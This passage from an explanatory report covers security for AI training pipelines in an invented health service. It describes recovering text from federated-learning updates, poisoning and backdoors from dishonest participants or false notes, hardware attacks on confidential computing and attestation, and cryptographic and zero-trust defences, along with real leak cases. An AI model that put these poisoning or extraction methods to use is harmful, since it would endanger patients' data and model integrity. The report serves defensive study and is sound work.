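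In one test, the average covered 128 sentences from film reviews, each up to 16 tokens long. The attack recovered 51 of them exactly on the first pass and 49 more after subtracting those, with no false matches. Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates and reveals only their sum, would not by itself stop an attack that starts from the average.

Shrikanth and colleagues found the same recovery rate across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates, which seems to contradict the image results. The rate may have stayed the same because fine-tuning barely moves the weights, so the gradients from successive steps are nearly the same and their total still looks like one gradient. The study did not establish this explanation, which would be less likely to hold for hundreds of steps at a high learning rate.

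Longer texts and larger totals weakened the attack more clearly. On emails, it recovered every sentence when sentences were capped at 16 to 48 tokens, but at 96 tokens recovery fell sharply and more of the matches were wrong. It also weakened as the total number of tokens grew relative to the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The best results were for totals up to four times the width. For a model with a width of 4,096, that is about 16,000 tokens, or 40 clinical notes of 400 tokens each. A training round on thousands of full-length notes would probably be much safer than one on a few dozen short messages.

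The full attack also requires a particular model design, and a reduced version for other designs was less accurate. Adding random noise to the updates prevented exact recovery at every noise level the team tried, but clipping the updates made no difference. The noise can reduce the model's accuracy, as it can in differentially private training.

### What this means for a group of hospitals

This uncertainty can affect real projects. In a Swedish pilot, Sahlgrenska University Hospital and the regional health authority in Halland wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They used no real personal data during the pilot, according to *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023), a presentation by Sweden's privacy authority, IMY. Valadi and colleagues report that IMY concluded the local models' weights might contain sensitive information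 that another participant could reconstruct, and that the project was not extended. They add that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning where organisations assess the risks properly.

The hospitals planned to use tables of patient data, so the image tests don't settle their case. Before using real records, a similar project could test for leaks by attacking its own updates, with the model, batch size and number of local steps it plans to use. It should include unusual patients in the test and count exact recoveries separately from plausible guesses.

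Federated learning also makes poisoned records harder to find, because no one outside a hospital can read its notes. Valadi and colleagues cite research in which a small fraction of dishonest participants poisoned the shared model, but also later work that found several such attacks much weaker under realistic conditions. With 20 equally weighted hospitals, each hospital's update counts for a twentieth of the average. A dishonest hospital can offset this by sending an update 20 times as large, unless the coordinator limits the size of each update.

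## What does encryption protect during training?

A hospital can encrypt its notes at almost every stage of training, but a person or program has to decrypt them each time they work on them. Following one note through the invented health service shows how often that happens.

### One note, from the ward to the model

A doctor writes in a patient's record that a 61-year-old man has chest pain and is allergic to penicillin. The record system sends the note over TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages, and stores it encrypted with AES-256, which the NSA guidance describes as the industry standard. An AES-256 key has 256 bits, so a thief guessing it would face about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

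| Stage | Protection from encryption | Who can still read the note |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor writes it | None on the screen | The doctor and colleagues with access to the record |
| It travels to the record system | TLS | The programs at each end |
| It sits in cloud storage | AES-256 | Anyone with the key, or with a login that makes the system decrypt it |
| A labeller summarises it | TLS on the way there | The labeller |
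| An engineer removes names | None while the tool is running | The engineer, and anyone who can open the tool's logs |
| The model trains on it | Usually none in memory | Whoever controls the training machine |
| The finished model is in use | AES-256 for the stored weights | Possibly a user, if the model memorised the note |

The people in the right-hand column can read the note without breaking the encryption. A thief with a doctor's login can read it because the system decrypts it for any logged-in user. During ordinary training, the note also sits unencrypted in the machine's memory, where an administrator or the cloud company could copy it.

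### Why a false note survives

If the doctor is the attacker and writes a note containing false advice, the record system still encrypts, sends and stores it, and the training program later recovers exactly what the doctor typed. A cipher has to return every message unchanged, so it preserves the poisoned note just as it preserves the one about the allergy.

Authenticated encryption also detects tampering. The system uses the secret key to calculate a short tag from the encrypted note and stores the two together. If an intruder alters even one digit of the encrypted note, the tag no longer matches and the system will not decrypt it. This stops a cloud company or a backup thief without the key from inserting their own note.

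Checking the tag can't reveal that the doctor's note is false, because the system calculated the tag after the doctor wrote the note. It also can't reveal that an employee with the key decrypted a genuine note, changed it and encrypted it again. Even an outsider without the key may be able to replace a note with an older copy of it, whose tag is still valid. If the doctor hadn't yet recorded the allergy in that copy, the allergy disappears from the record. To catch this, the system has to track which version is the latest.

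The NSA guidance also recommends cryptographic hashes, which dataset maintainers use to detect swapped images. A hash can't reveal poison that was already in the data when the hash was made, so the guidance tells organisations to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material, as far as possible, before accepting it. Somebody has to read the data to do this, and encryption is meant to limit who can read it.

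### Training inside protected hardware

Confidential computing tries to protect the note while the training program uses it. The processor sets aside a protected area called a trusted execution environment. It blocks other software, including the cloud company's own operating system, from reading this area, and in many designs it also encrypts the area's contents in memory (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Intel's older SGX technology protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others.

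The health service also needs to know that the distant machine really is protected and is running the right program. Attestation provides the evidence:

1. The processor starts the protected virtual machine and records a fingerprint of the code it loaded, known as the launch measurement.
2. It puts the measurement in a report and signs the report with a key derived from a secret inside the chip.
3. The health service checks the signature against certificates from the chip's manufacturer.
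4. If the measurement matches the expected training program, the service sends the key that decrypts the notes.

In principle, the cloud company can then run the training without being able to read the notes. But the attestation report describes only the program and the machine, so a correctly attested program will still train on the doctor's false note along with the others.

### How much slower is it?

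The slowdown from encryption depends mainly on how much data leaves the graphics processor, the chip that does most of the computation in training. Nvidia's H100 can protect data in its own memory, but when data travels outside the chip, the sender has to encrypt it and the receiver has to decrypt it. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues tested language models answering questions on an H100 and found a slowdown below 7% for most typical requests.

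Protection slows training more when the work is spread over several processors, because they have to exchange gradients at every step. Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that with four protected graphics processors, each training step took 8 times as long on average as without protection, and up to 41.6 times as long for the worst-affected model. A six-hour job would then take two days on average and more than ten days at worst. Nvidia advertises that its later Blackwell processors encrypt the links between chips in hardware with almost no loss of speed, which would remove most of this slowdown if that holds for training.

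A project that fine-tunes a small model on one processor avoids the exchange altogether. The invented health service could probably work this way.

### The attacks of 2025

Three attacks in the autumn of 2025 showed that someone with a cheap device and a few minutes of physical access to the server could defeat this protection. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. A fourth attack followed in September 2026.

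| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of parts | What the device does | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects memory addresses | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 | Discards data on its way to memory | Intel Scalable SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

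The attacker needs physical access to the motherboard. KU Leuven, whose researchers co-developed Battering RAM, suggests that maintenance staff or a government could get it. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system and takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). An outside hacker would find it hard to get physical access. A cloud company already has both physical access and control of the operating system, and confidential computing is supposed to protect data from that company.

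Battering RAM makes two memory addresses point to the same physical location. The attacker can then use an address they control to reach the protected program's memory. Intel (2025) says this allows an attacker to read and write arbitrary SGX-protected memory.

WireTap and TEE.fail are attacks that only observe memory traffic. They work because current servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. An attacker who learns which encrypted text stands for which value can recognise that value when it appears again. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, watched Intel's signing program fill a table with intermediate values. They matched the program's later reads to the table's entries and recovered the signing key from a single signature.

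Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory on a server, compared with 512 megabytes before.

The stolen key puts more than one machine's data at risk, because the attacker can use it to sign a report for a computer that has no protection at all. The health service would find the signature valid and send the key that decrypts its notes. Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a different computer's report as their own, then ran a chatbot interface without any protection. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature meant to hide encrypted memory from the host.

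### What the chip makers said

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop attackers with physical access to the hardware. Intel said its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality under physical attack and no protection against alteration or replay. It did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities in the public CVE register, but it recommended an optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors, which adds protection against address manipulation like Battering RAM's. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its reply to that attack.

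AMD planned no fix for Battering RAM (AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025)) or TEE.fail (AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025)), and gave the same reason for both.

A quick fix seems unlikely. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

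The makers' position is consistent with their technical documents, but customers get less protection than the usual sales pitch suggests. A hospital that chooses confidential computing because it doesn't trust its cloud company still has to trust the company's technicians, its suppliers and the security of its buildings.

### DDRop and the software attacks of 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits the same kind of gap as swapping in an older copy of the patient's note. The interposer causes an error when the processor tries to write to memory, then blocks the signal that would report the error. The memory keeps its old contents, which still decrypt correctly, so the processor treats them as current.

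The team used this against Intel TDX by discarding the blank entries meant to initialise a page table, the map that tells a virtual machine which parts of memory it may use. The old data left in their place gave the attacker's virtual machine access to any physical address. With that access, each attempt to switch a victim's machine into debug mode had a 50% chance of success. After a successful attempt, the attacker could copy the machine's memory in readable form and restore the original state so that the victim noticed nothing.

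Those results apply to TDX's default setting, as The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) points out. Intel's stronger integrity mode prevents an attacker from tampering with other customers' machines in this way. Even in that mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could overwrite the launch measurement of their own virtual machine. A machine with a hidden backdoor could therefore present a correctly signed report that it was running the hospital's approved program. The attacker needs only one brief visit to install the device and can do the rest through software.

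Several other attacks on AMD's technology need no visit at all:

- Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, redirected traffic between parts of the processor while it was starting up, so that it skipped essential protections. This let a malicious host read and write protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports a 100% success rate.
- XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a related attack from September 2026, which sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device under the attacker's control instead of to memory.
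- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the secret seed behind the attestation key on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.
- *SKYFALL* recovers data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache.

These attacks matter more than the interposers for a hospital that rents servers, because a malicious administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the host, could carry them out remotely on many machines. Manufacturers can often fix start-up software more easily than memory encryption, so a hospital should at least require its supplier to install updates promptly and check the version in each report.

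### Knowing where the machine is

Attestation normally shows what a machine is running but not who has it. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a supposedly attested connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The weakness affected real products, including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

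One partial remedy is to check that the machine belongs to a trusted organisation. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of every processor it owns, and can cancel the certificate if it sells or loses the server. A customer compares the identifier in the attestation report with the certificate. This still works if an attacker has stolen a signing key from another machine, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to that machine's identifier. The check added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

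Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's own machines. A dishonest technician at the data centre would break that assumption. The scheme could stop a stranger from impersonating the hospital's cloud company, but it doesn't protect the hospital from the company itself.

Confidential computing is still useful. An administrator who could otherwise copy the notes from memory needs an interposer or an unpatched flaw, and a good deal of skill. A hospital should treat it as an extra obstacle and avoid sending any data it would not trust the supplier with.

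### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the hardware. The hospital encrypts its data and sends it to a server, which calculates with the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result. Only the hospital can decrypt it.

A simple scheme that van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues published in 2010 shows how this is possible. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a 1, the hospital adds a small even number and a multiple of the key. Two encryptions of 1 might be

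1 + 6 + 7 × 101 = 714

1 + 4 + 5 × 101 = 510

The hospital decrypts a number by dividing it by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd, which means 1, or even, which means 0. The server can multiply the two encrypted numbers, getting 364,140, without knowing the key. Dividing that product by 101 leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the hospital correctly gets 1.

The remainders are a kind of noise that hides the data, and they grow with each multiplication. The original remainders, 7 and 5, multiplied to 35. If the server multiplies the result by 510 once more, the remainder should be 35 × 5 = 175. But 175 is bigger than the key, so dividing by the key leaves 74, which is even, and the hospital gets 0 instead of 1. Real schemes use enormous numbers to delay this problem, and they can refresh an encrypted value to reduce its noise. Refreshing takes a lot of computation, and training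 a neural network involves a very long chain of multiplications.

Neural networks also use functions that don't consist of additions and multiplications, so the server has to replace them with approximations. Developers therefore tend to train only a small part of a model under encryption. In HETAL, a system that Lee, Lee and colleagues presented in 2023, the data owner runs an existing model on its own machine and encrypts the features the model produces. The server then trains only a final classification layer on the encrypted features. Training took 9 to 57 minutes on five standard datasets and matched the accuracy of unencrypted training.

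Rho and colleagues went further in 2025 by fine-tuning a small adapter inside a BERT-style language model, an older design much smaller than current chatbots. They changed the model's structure to suit encryption, which made fine-tuning nearly seven times as fast as with the usual structure, and its performance stayed close to that of unencrypted models. A hospital could use a system like HETAL to train a classifier for diagnosis codes. Fine-tuning a whole model with 8 billion weights to write summaries would take far more computation than training that classifier or the BERT adapter.

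### Splitting the data between servers

Secure multi-party computation divides each number among several servers so that none of them learns it. Suppose two servers work with numbers from 0 to 999, wrapping round to 0 after 999. The hospital splits a 3 into 615 and 388, which add up to 1,003 and wrap round to 3. It splits a 5 into 240 and 765. The first server adds 615 and 240 to get 855. The second adds 388 and 765 to get 1,153, which wraps round to 153. The two results add up to 1,008, which wraps round to 8, the correct sum. Each server has seen only random-looking numbers.

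Addition is fast because each server works alone. Multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages, and the more complicated functions in a neural network require many, so training speed depends heavily on the speed of the connection between them. The servers also have to belong to organisations that won't combine their pieces, because in this example any two that did could read everything.

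In 2022, Keller and Sun trained a small image classifier entirely in this way. After 3.5 hours of training, it recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, within 0.2 percentage points of the same network after ordinary training. Ordinary training takes minutes at most on a modern graphics processor. That same year, Watson, Wagh and Popa used graphics processors to train VGG, a larger image classifier from 2014, in a little over a day.

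Language models are harder to train this way. Dong and colleagues reported in 2023 that their system needed about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, it would take nearly 17 hours just to generate a 200-token summary with a finished model. Newer systems may well be much faster, but they would have to improve by several orders of magnitude before a clinic could routinely fine-tune a large model this way.

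Both methods also make poisoning harder to investigate. The server can't read the notes, so it can't detect a false one, and the hospital has to check them before encrypting or splitting them.

### Adding up updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation uses a similar idea for a much simpler calculation, the sum of the hospitals' updates in federated learning.

Suppose three hospitals have the updates 3, 5 and 4. Real updates contain millions of numbers, but each number works the same way. Every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital in the pair adds it and the other subtracts it. If hospitals A and B choose 20, A and C choose 7, and B and C choose 11, they send

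| Hospital | Update | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 20 + 7 | 30 |
| B | 5 | − 20 + 11 | −4 |
| C | 4 | − 7 − 11 | −14 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The masks cancel, so the coordinator learns that the total is 12. In practice the numbers wrap round, as in the example with two servers, and the masks can take any value in the range. Each hospital's masked number then reveals nothing about its update.

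Hospitals sometimes lose their connection in the middle of a round, which would leave some masks without their opposites. Bonawitz and colleagues solved this in 2017 by having participants share pieces of the information used to generate the masks, so that the others can reconstruct the missing ones. With 1,024 participants and about a million numbers each, their protocol sent 1.73 times as much data as ordinary updates would, a modest increase compared with the other cryptographic methods.

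The total still reveals some information. Hospital A can subtract its own 3 and learn that the other two add up to 9, and if A and B share their updates with each other, they can work out C's exactly. This is harder with larger groups, although the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues recovered whole sentences from an average.

### When one hospital sends 400

Secure aggregation also hides a dishonest hospital. If one of the three sends 400 instead of its real update, the total becomes 407, 408 or 409, depending on which one did it. The coordinator can't tell which hospital is responsible because it doesn't know the honest updates. If it knows that honest updates never exceed 10, it can tell that a total above 30 is wrong. It can throw the round away, but then the dishonest hospital can stop the project by sending a bad update every round.

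A more careful attacker would send 12. The total would be 19, 20 or 21, which looks perfectly normal.

Without the masks, the coordinator could inspect the three updates and reject the 400. The masks keep it from reconstructing patients' records, but they also keep it from finding the poison, so researchers have looked for ways to check an update without revealing it.

### Proving that an update is within bounds

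A zero-knowledge proof lets a hospital convince the coordinator that a hidden number meets some condition without revealing the number. The hospital first sends a commitment, which hides the number from the coordinator and prevents the hospital from changing it later. The hospital then proves that the committed number lies between, say, 0 and 10. It can't produce a valid proof for a number outside that range, such as 12 or 400.

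RoFL (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023) adds such proofs to secure aggregation. It can limit each number in an update or the update's overall length. EIFFeL (Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2022) instead has each participant split its update into pieces and give them to the others, who check the update together without being able to read it. EIFFeL can apply tests other than size limits if the participants agree on them beforehand, and it leaves out any update that fails.

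With 100 participants, 10% of them dishonest, EIFFeL trained a classifier of handwritten digits in 2.4 seconds per round, and the classifier was as accurate as one trained without poison. The amount of computation grows with the number of weights, however, and even a small adapter for a language model can have millions. Proofs for such an update would take far longer, so a group of hospitals would probably want to train as few weights as possible.

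Size limits work against attackers who need one huge update. Lycklama and colleagues found that these limits stopped some severe attacks, but also explain why no limit can stop every attack. A useful model must learn about unusual patients, sometimes from a single hospital. An update that teaches it a rare disease may look much like one that teaches it a backdoor, so a limit strict enough to exclude the backdoor could exclude the disease too.

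An attacker can also get around a limit by spreading the attack over many rounds. Suppose hospital C's honest update would be 4 in every round, but it always sends 10, the largest value allowed. The extra 6 per round adds up to 600 over 100 rounds, which is more than C would have gained by sending 400 once. The honest hospitals' later updates may undo some of this, but all of C's proofs will be valid.

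Hospital C can send a poisoned update without being dishonest. If a clinician there has written 90 false notes, the hospital will follow the protocol exactly and produce a normal-sized update that contains the poison. A proof of an update's size doesn't show whether the notes behind it are true.

The hospitals could instead run the coordinator's program inside protected hardware. The program could inspect each update, compare it with the others and reject suspicious ones, while the coordinator's staff saw only the result. This avoids most of the overhead of the proofs and allows more detailed checks, but the hospitals would again rely on hardware that researchers have repeatedly broken.

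### What the finished model can still reveal

All these methods are designed to produce the same model as ordinary training, or one very close to it. If a model would memorise the patient's note in ordinary training, it will probably also memorise it when trained inside protected hardware or on encrypted numbers. Once the owner decrypts the model and deploys it, users can query it as usual.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, argue that this problem goes beyond the limits of current tools, because people train a model on data so that its answers will reflect that data, and hiding the data from the model's users conflicts with that purpose. They recommend removing private data before training, or fine-tuning on it and giving access only to people authorised to see the model's output. Their argument is strongest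 for a model that has to recall individual facts, but differential privacy is another option when a model needs only general patterns.

The NSA guidance similarly advises organisations to generally classify an AI system's output at the same level of sensitivity as its input. For the invented health service, this would mean treating every summary as confidential and letting only staff who could open the original notes use the model. The service built the model for doctors across the region, and this rule would exclude many of them. If the service gives them access anyway and one of them gets the model to reproduce the note about the man with chest pain, TLS won't prevent the leak, because it only encrypts the text on its way to that doctor's screen.

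## Does zero trust protect a training pipeline?

Zero trust checks whether each request for a decrypted note is allowed, which encryption doesn't do. It is most useful against a thief who has got into one computer and wants to reach the others. It does much less to stop people who misuse access their jobs require.

### How a request gets through

In an older network, a firewall guards the edge, and anyone who gets past it can reach most of what is inside. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where passengers go through security once and then mix freely in the boarding area. Zero trust puts a checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting, so that getting past any one checkpoint gives access to very little.

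Suppose that one of the invented health service's labellers opens a note:

1. A gateway in front of the notes, called the policy enforcement point, holds the request.
2. A program called the policy engine decides whether to allow it. It considers who is asking, what that person's job requires, whether the laptop has its security updates and whether the request fits the person's usual pattern.
3. If the answer is yes, a third component, the policy administrator, opens the connection and can issue a credential that works only for that session.
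4. The gateway watches the connection and closes it when the session ends or the policy engine withdraws its approval.

The training program goes through the same steps when it asks for the dataset.

### From seven principles to pipeline rules

Rose and colleagues set out seven principles, which they describe as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. They wrote them for computer networks in general. For the health service's training pipeline, they might become the following rules:

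| Principle | Rule for the health service |
|---|---|
| Treat every data source and computing service as something to protect | List every copy of the notes, including backups and error logs, and give each its own access rule |
| Secure all communication, wherever it comes from | Make a training machine in the hospital's basement prove its identity just as a rented one must |
| Grant access for one session, with the fewest rights the task needs | Let the training program read the final dataset but not change it |
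| Take current circumstances into account as well as identity | Refuse a labeller who suddenly asks for 5,000 notes from an unfamiliar laptop |
| Monitor the condition of every device and program | Block machines that lack security updates or run unapproved software |
| Check identity and permission before access, and keep rechecking | Require a second proof of identity at login, and end the session if the user's behaviour changes |
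| Collect information and use it to improve security | Log every read and every change, and have somebody review the log |

People and training jobs need separate identities. If the training program runs under an engineer's login, the log won't show which of them did what, and a thief who takes over the program can reach everything the engineer can. But a program can't type in a code from a phone, so it usually proves its identity with a stored key, which a thief can copy. In 2020, Rose and colleagues said it was an open issue how automated security programs should identify themselves, and training jobs have the same problem. Attestation partly solves this, because the service can release a key only to a machine that is running the approved program.

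Limiting each person's access reduces how much data a thief can reach with a stolen login. If ten labellers split 20,000 notes evenly, each has 2,000. If the service releases 40 notes a day to each labeller and closes the finished ones, a thief who steals one login sees 40 notes on the first day. Without such limits, the thief could copy the whole collection in minutes. Short-lived credentials also help, because a key that expires at the end of a six-hour training job is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next morning.

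The service should also separate the stages of the pipeline. Minnich and colleagues showed that a poisoned dataset or checkpoint can run an attacker's program, so the service should first open any download on a machine that holds no notes and has no internet connection. Keeping the training machine offline too would stop a hidden program from sending the notes out directly, but not from making the model memorise secrets that an attacker could later extract by asking it questions.

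For poisoning, the log of changes matters more than the log of reads. If a second person must approve every change to the final training file, an engineer who wants to poison it needs an accomplice or a careless reviewer.

Attackers can target the access checkpoints themselves. An administrator who can rewrite the policy engine's rules can let anyone in, and an intruder who reads the stored rules can learn which accounts are worth stealing. Rose and colleagues also warn that if the policy engine goes offline, the whole organisation may stop working. A hospital would therefore want to keep its training pipeline's access checkpoints separate from the ones doctors need to open patients' records.

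### Checking files as well as people

A downloaded model has no login to verify, so the service has to check the file itself. A hash can reveal a changed file, but if the hash is on the same website as the model, an attacker who controls the website can replace both.

A digital signature can reveal whether a file was altered after its publisher signed it. The publisher calculates the file's hash and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but an attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, supports a tool that does this for AI models. A large model consists of many files, so the tool hashes each one, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The check fails if any listed file changes.

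A provenance record covers a dataset's whole history rather than a single file. In the health service, the record system could sign the export of 20,000 notes, an engineer could sign the version without names, each labeller could sign their own summaries, and two people could sign the final file. Each entry would contain the hash of the entry before it. If somebody later altered the engineer's entry, its hash would no longer match the one in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite and re-sign every later entry, which would take the other signers' keys.

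The record is most useful after something goes wrong. If a reader finds one false note, the service can look up everything the same doctor wrote and every model trained on it. Without the record, the service might have to treat the entire dataset as suspect.

Still, a signature proves where a note came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the note is true. The NSA guidance describes the same limit for content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. They give context but don't show whether the content is true. Signatures also depend on the signing key staying secure. If an attacker takes over the system that signs a company's releases, a malicious release will carry a valid signature.

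Permanent records can conflict with patients' rights, because a patient may withdraw consent and ask the service to delete their notes. The NSA guidance recommends a database that only allows additions, but accepts that organisations may need to delete old material. One solution is to keep the notes outside the permanent record and store only their hashes in it.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

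The NSA wrote this guidance with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published the same text. Five of the guidance's ten recommended practices concern the files: tracing where data came from, checking hashes, signing every revision, encrypting the data, and storing it on certified devices. The others are to use zero trust and protected hardware, control access according to sensitivity, use privacy methods such as differential privacy where resources allow, wipe old drives, and keep reassessing the risks.

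The more specific advice is that whoever changes a dataset should personally sign the new version, and that the database should have a certificate that the training program checks before each run. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the training and audit the whole database. Buyers should also consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model contains no known compromised data. This certificate has limited value because it covers only known compromises, so a supplier could honestly sign it without having found a well-hidden backdoor.

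The advice on access and record-keeping is sound, but some of the advice on poisoning is outdated. The guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. The later experiments by Souly, Clarke and their colleagues suggest that this often doesn't help and can even strengthen a backdoor.

The guidance also suggests that a slow decline in a model's performance probably reflects natural changes in the data, while a sudden and dramatic change probably means an attack. A backdoor might cause neither, so an organisation that monitored only accuracy would miss it.

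For web data, the agencies recommend trusting information that appears on many sites, since an attacker would have to poison all of them. That could work for photographs of common objects with English captions. In a small language, a true fact about a local politician may appear on only two or three sites, while the Pravda network can put a false one on hundreds. The guidance advises organisations that can't check web data properly not to use it until better systems for establishing trust exist. For many small languages, this would mean giving up a large part of the available text.

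### What the evidence can show

The guidance lists sensible practices but doesn't measure how many poisonings or leaks they prevent. NIST's practical guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), which followed in June 2025, describes 19 working examples that NIST built with 24 collaborators, including Microsoft, Google and Cisco. The examples show that an organisation can assemble zero trust from commercial products and use it for common tasks. Many of the collaborators sell those products, but this matters less than it would for a claim about results, because anyone can try to reproduce the examples.

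To measure how much zero trust protects AI training, researchers would have to compare similar pipelines with and without it and count the poisonings and leaks in each. Neither the NIST guide nor the joint guidance does this. Such a study would have to be very large. If 2% of organisations leaked training data each year and zero trust halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Their count would also leave out any poisoning that nobody had noticed.

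Surveys are easier to do but harder to interpret. An organisation that adopts zero trust probably also has more money and better security staff, so a lower rate of breaches might have little to do with zero trust. Security companies produce many of the figures, and some measure only how common the problem is. For example, Malwarebytes' *Be careful what you put in “anyone with the link” Google Docs* (2026) cites a scan of about 6.5 million Google Drive files by Metomic, a security company. The scan found that 40.2% contained sensitive information and 0.5%, or about 32,500, were fully public. It doesn't show whether stricter access rules would have reduced the number of public files.

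Laboratory prototypes such as RoFL and EIFFeL check each participant's update in federated learning, and researchers have measured how well they stop particular attacks. But these prototypes protect only one step of training, and the tests used experimental models rather than a hospital's working pipeline.

An organisation can learn more about its own system by running an attack test. The health service could lend a tester a labeller's login and ask them to try opening another labeller's notes, then changing the final training file. Both attempts should fail. It could also ask a clinician to add a few harmless marked notes to a test copy of the records, then check whether the notes reach the training set. They probably would, because the clinician's login permits writing notes.

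Past leaks also provide some evidence, because they show which control was missing. They can't show how often zero trust works, since the breaches it prevents go unreported.

### Microsoft's 38 terabytes

In 2023, the security company Wiz found that a link published by Microsoft's AI researchers gave access to an entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that the link was on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and was meant to let people download image-recognition models. The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

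The link contained an access token, a signed string that gives its holder access to stored files. The creator of a token chooses which files it covers, what it allows and when it expires. This one covered every file and allowed full control. It first appeared on GitHub in July 2020 with an expiry date in October 2021, which somebody then extended to October 2051. Microsoft cancelled the token in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it.

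The link gave full control, so anyone who had it could also have overwritten the models. The models' file format allowed them to include programs, so an attacker could have added one that ran on the computer of everyone who downloaded a model. A single badly made link created a risk of both leakage and tampering. Microsoft (2023) reported that the link exposed no customer data.

Either limiting the token to reading the public models or keeping those models in their own storage account, as Wiz recommends, would have prevented the leak. Microsoft advises customers to set tokens to expire within an hour, but that suits a training job better than a public download page, where a link has to keep working for years.

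Microsoft had one relevant control, a scanner that searched its public code for exposed tokens. The scanner found this link, but Microsoft wrongly dismissed the alert as a false alarm. Microsoft's report describes narrow permissions and short expiry times as good practice, but doesn't claim that the company had enforced them on its researchers. The storage system also made such limits hard to enforce. According to Wiz, administrators had no record of these tokens being created, and the storage account looked completely private to them. They could cancel a single token only by replacing the account's main key, which also cancelled every other token signed with it.

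### Scale AI's open documents

In 2025, Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI using Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarises an investigation by Business Insider, whose reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents. The documents included training data and at least seven of Google's confidential instruction manuals. Outsiders could edit some of them according to TechRepublic, or all 85 according to Malwarebytes.

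An outsider who can edit the labelling instructions could poison a dataset without touching the data. If somebody added a line telling labellers to leave out a drug's side effects, honest labellers might follow it in thousands of summaries. Comparing their work wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all leave out the same information. A pipeline should protect labelling instructions as carefully as the data, with a named editor and a record of every change.

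Requiring a login and limiting each contractor to their own projects would have kept out strangers who had a link. Scale claimed to have this kind of protection. In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, published in the same month as the investigation, Lennon and Levinson (2025) assured Scale's customers that the company kept each one's data "securely isolated" and met the SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP security standards.

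An audit covers a defined set of systems and procedures, so the shared documents may have been outside its scope. Customers should therefore ask which systems an audit covered and whether those included the tools that labellers use every day. According to Malwarebytes, Scale later stopped its users from sharing managed documents publicly.

### Mercor and a poisoned software package

In 2026, attackers breached Mercor, which recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed the breach to Nolan (2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*) and said it was one of thousands of companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM, free software that connects other programs to AI services.

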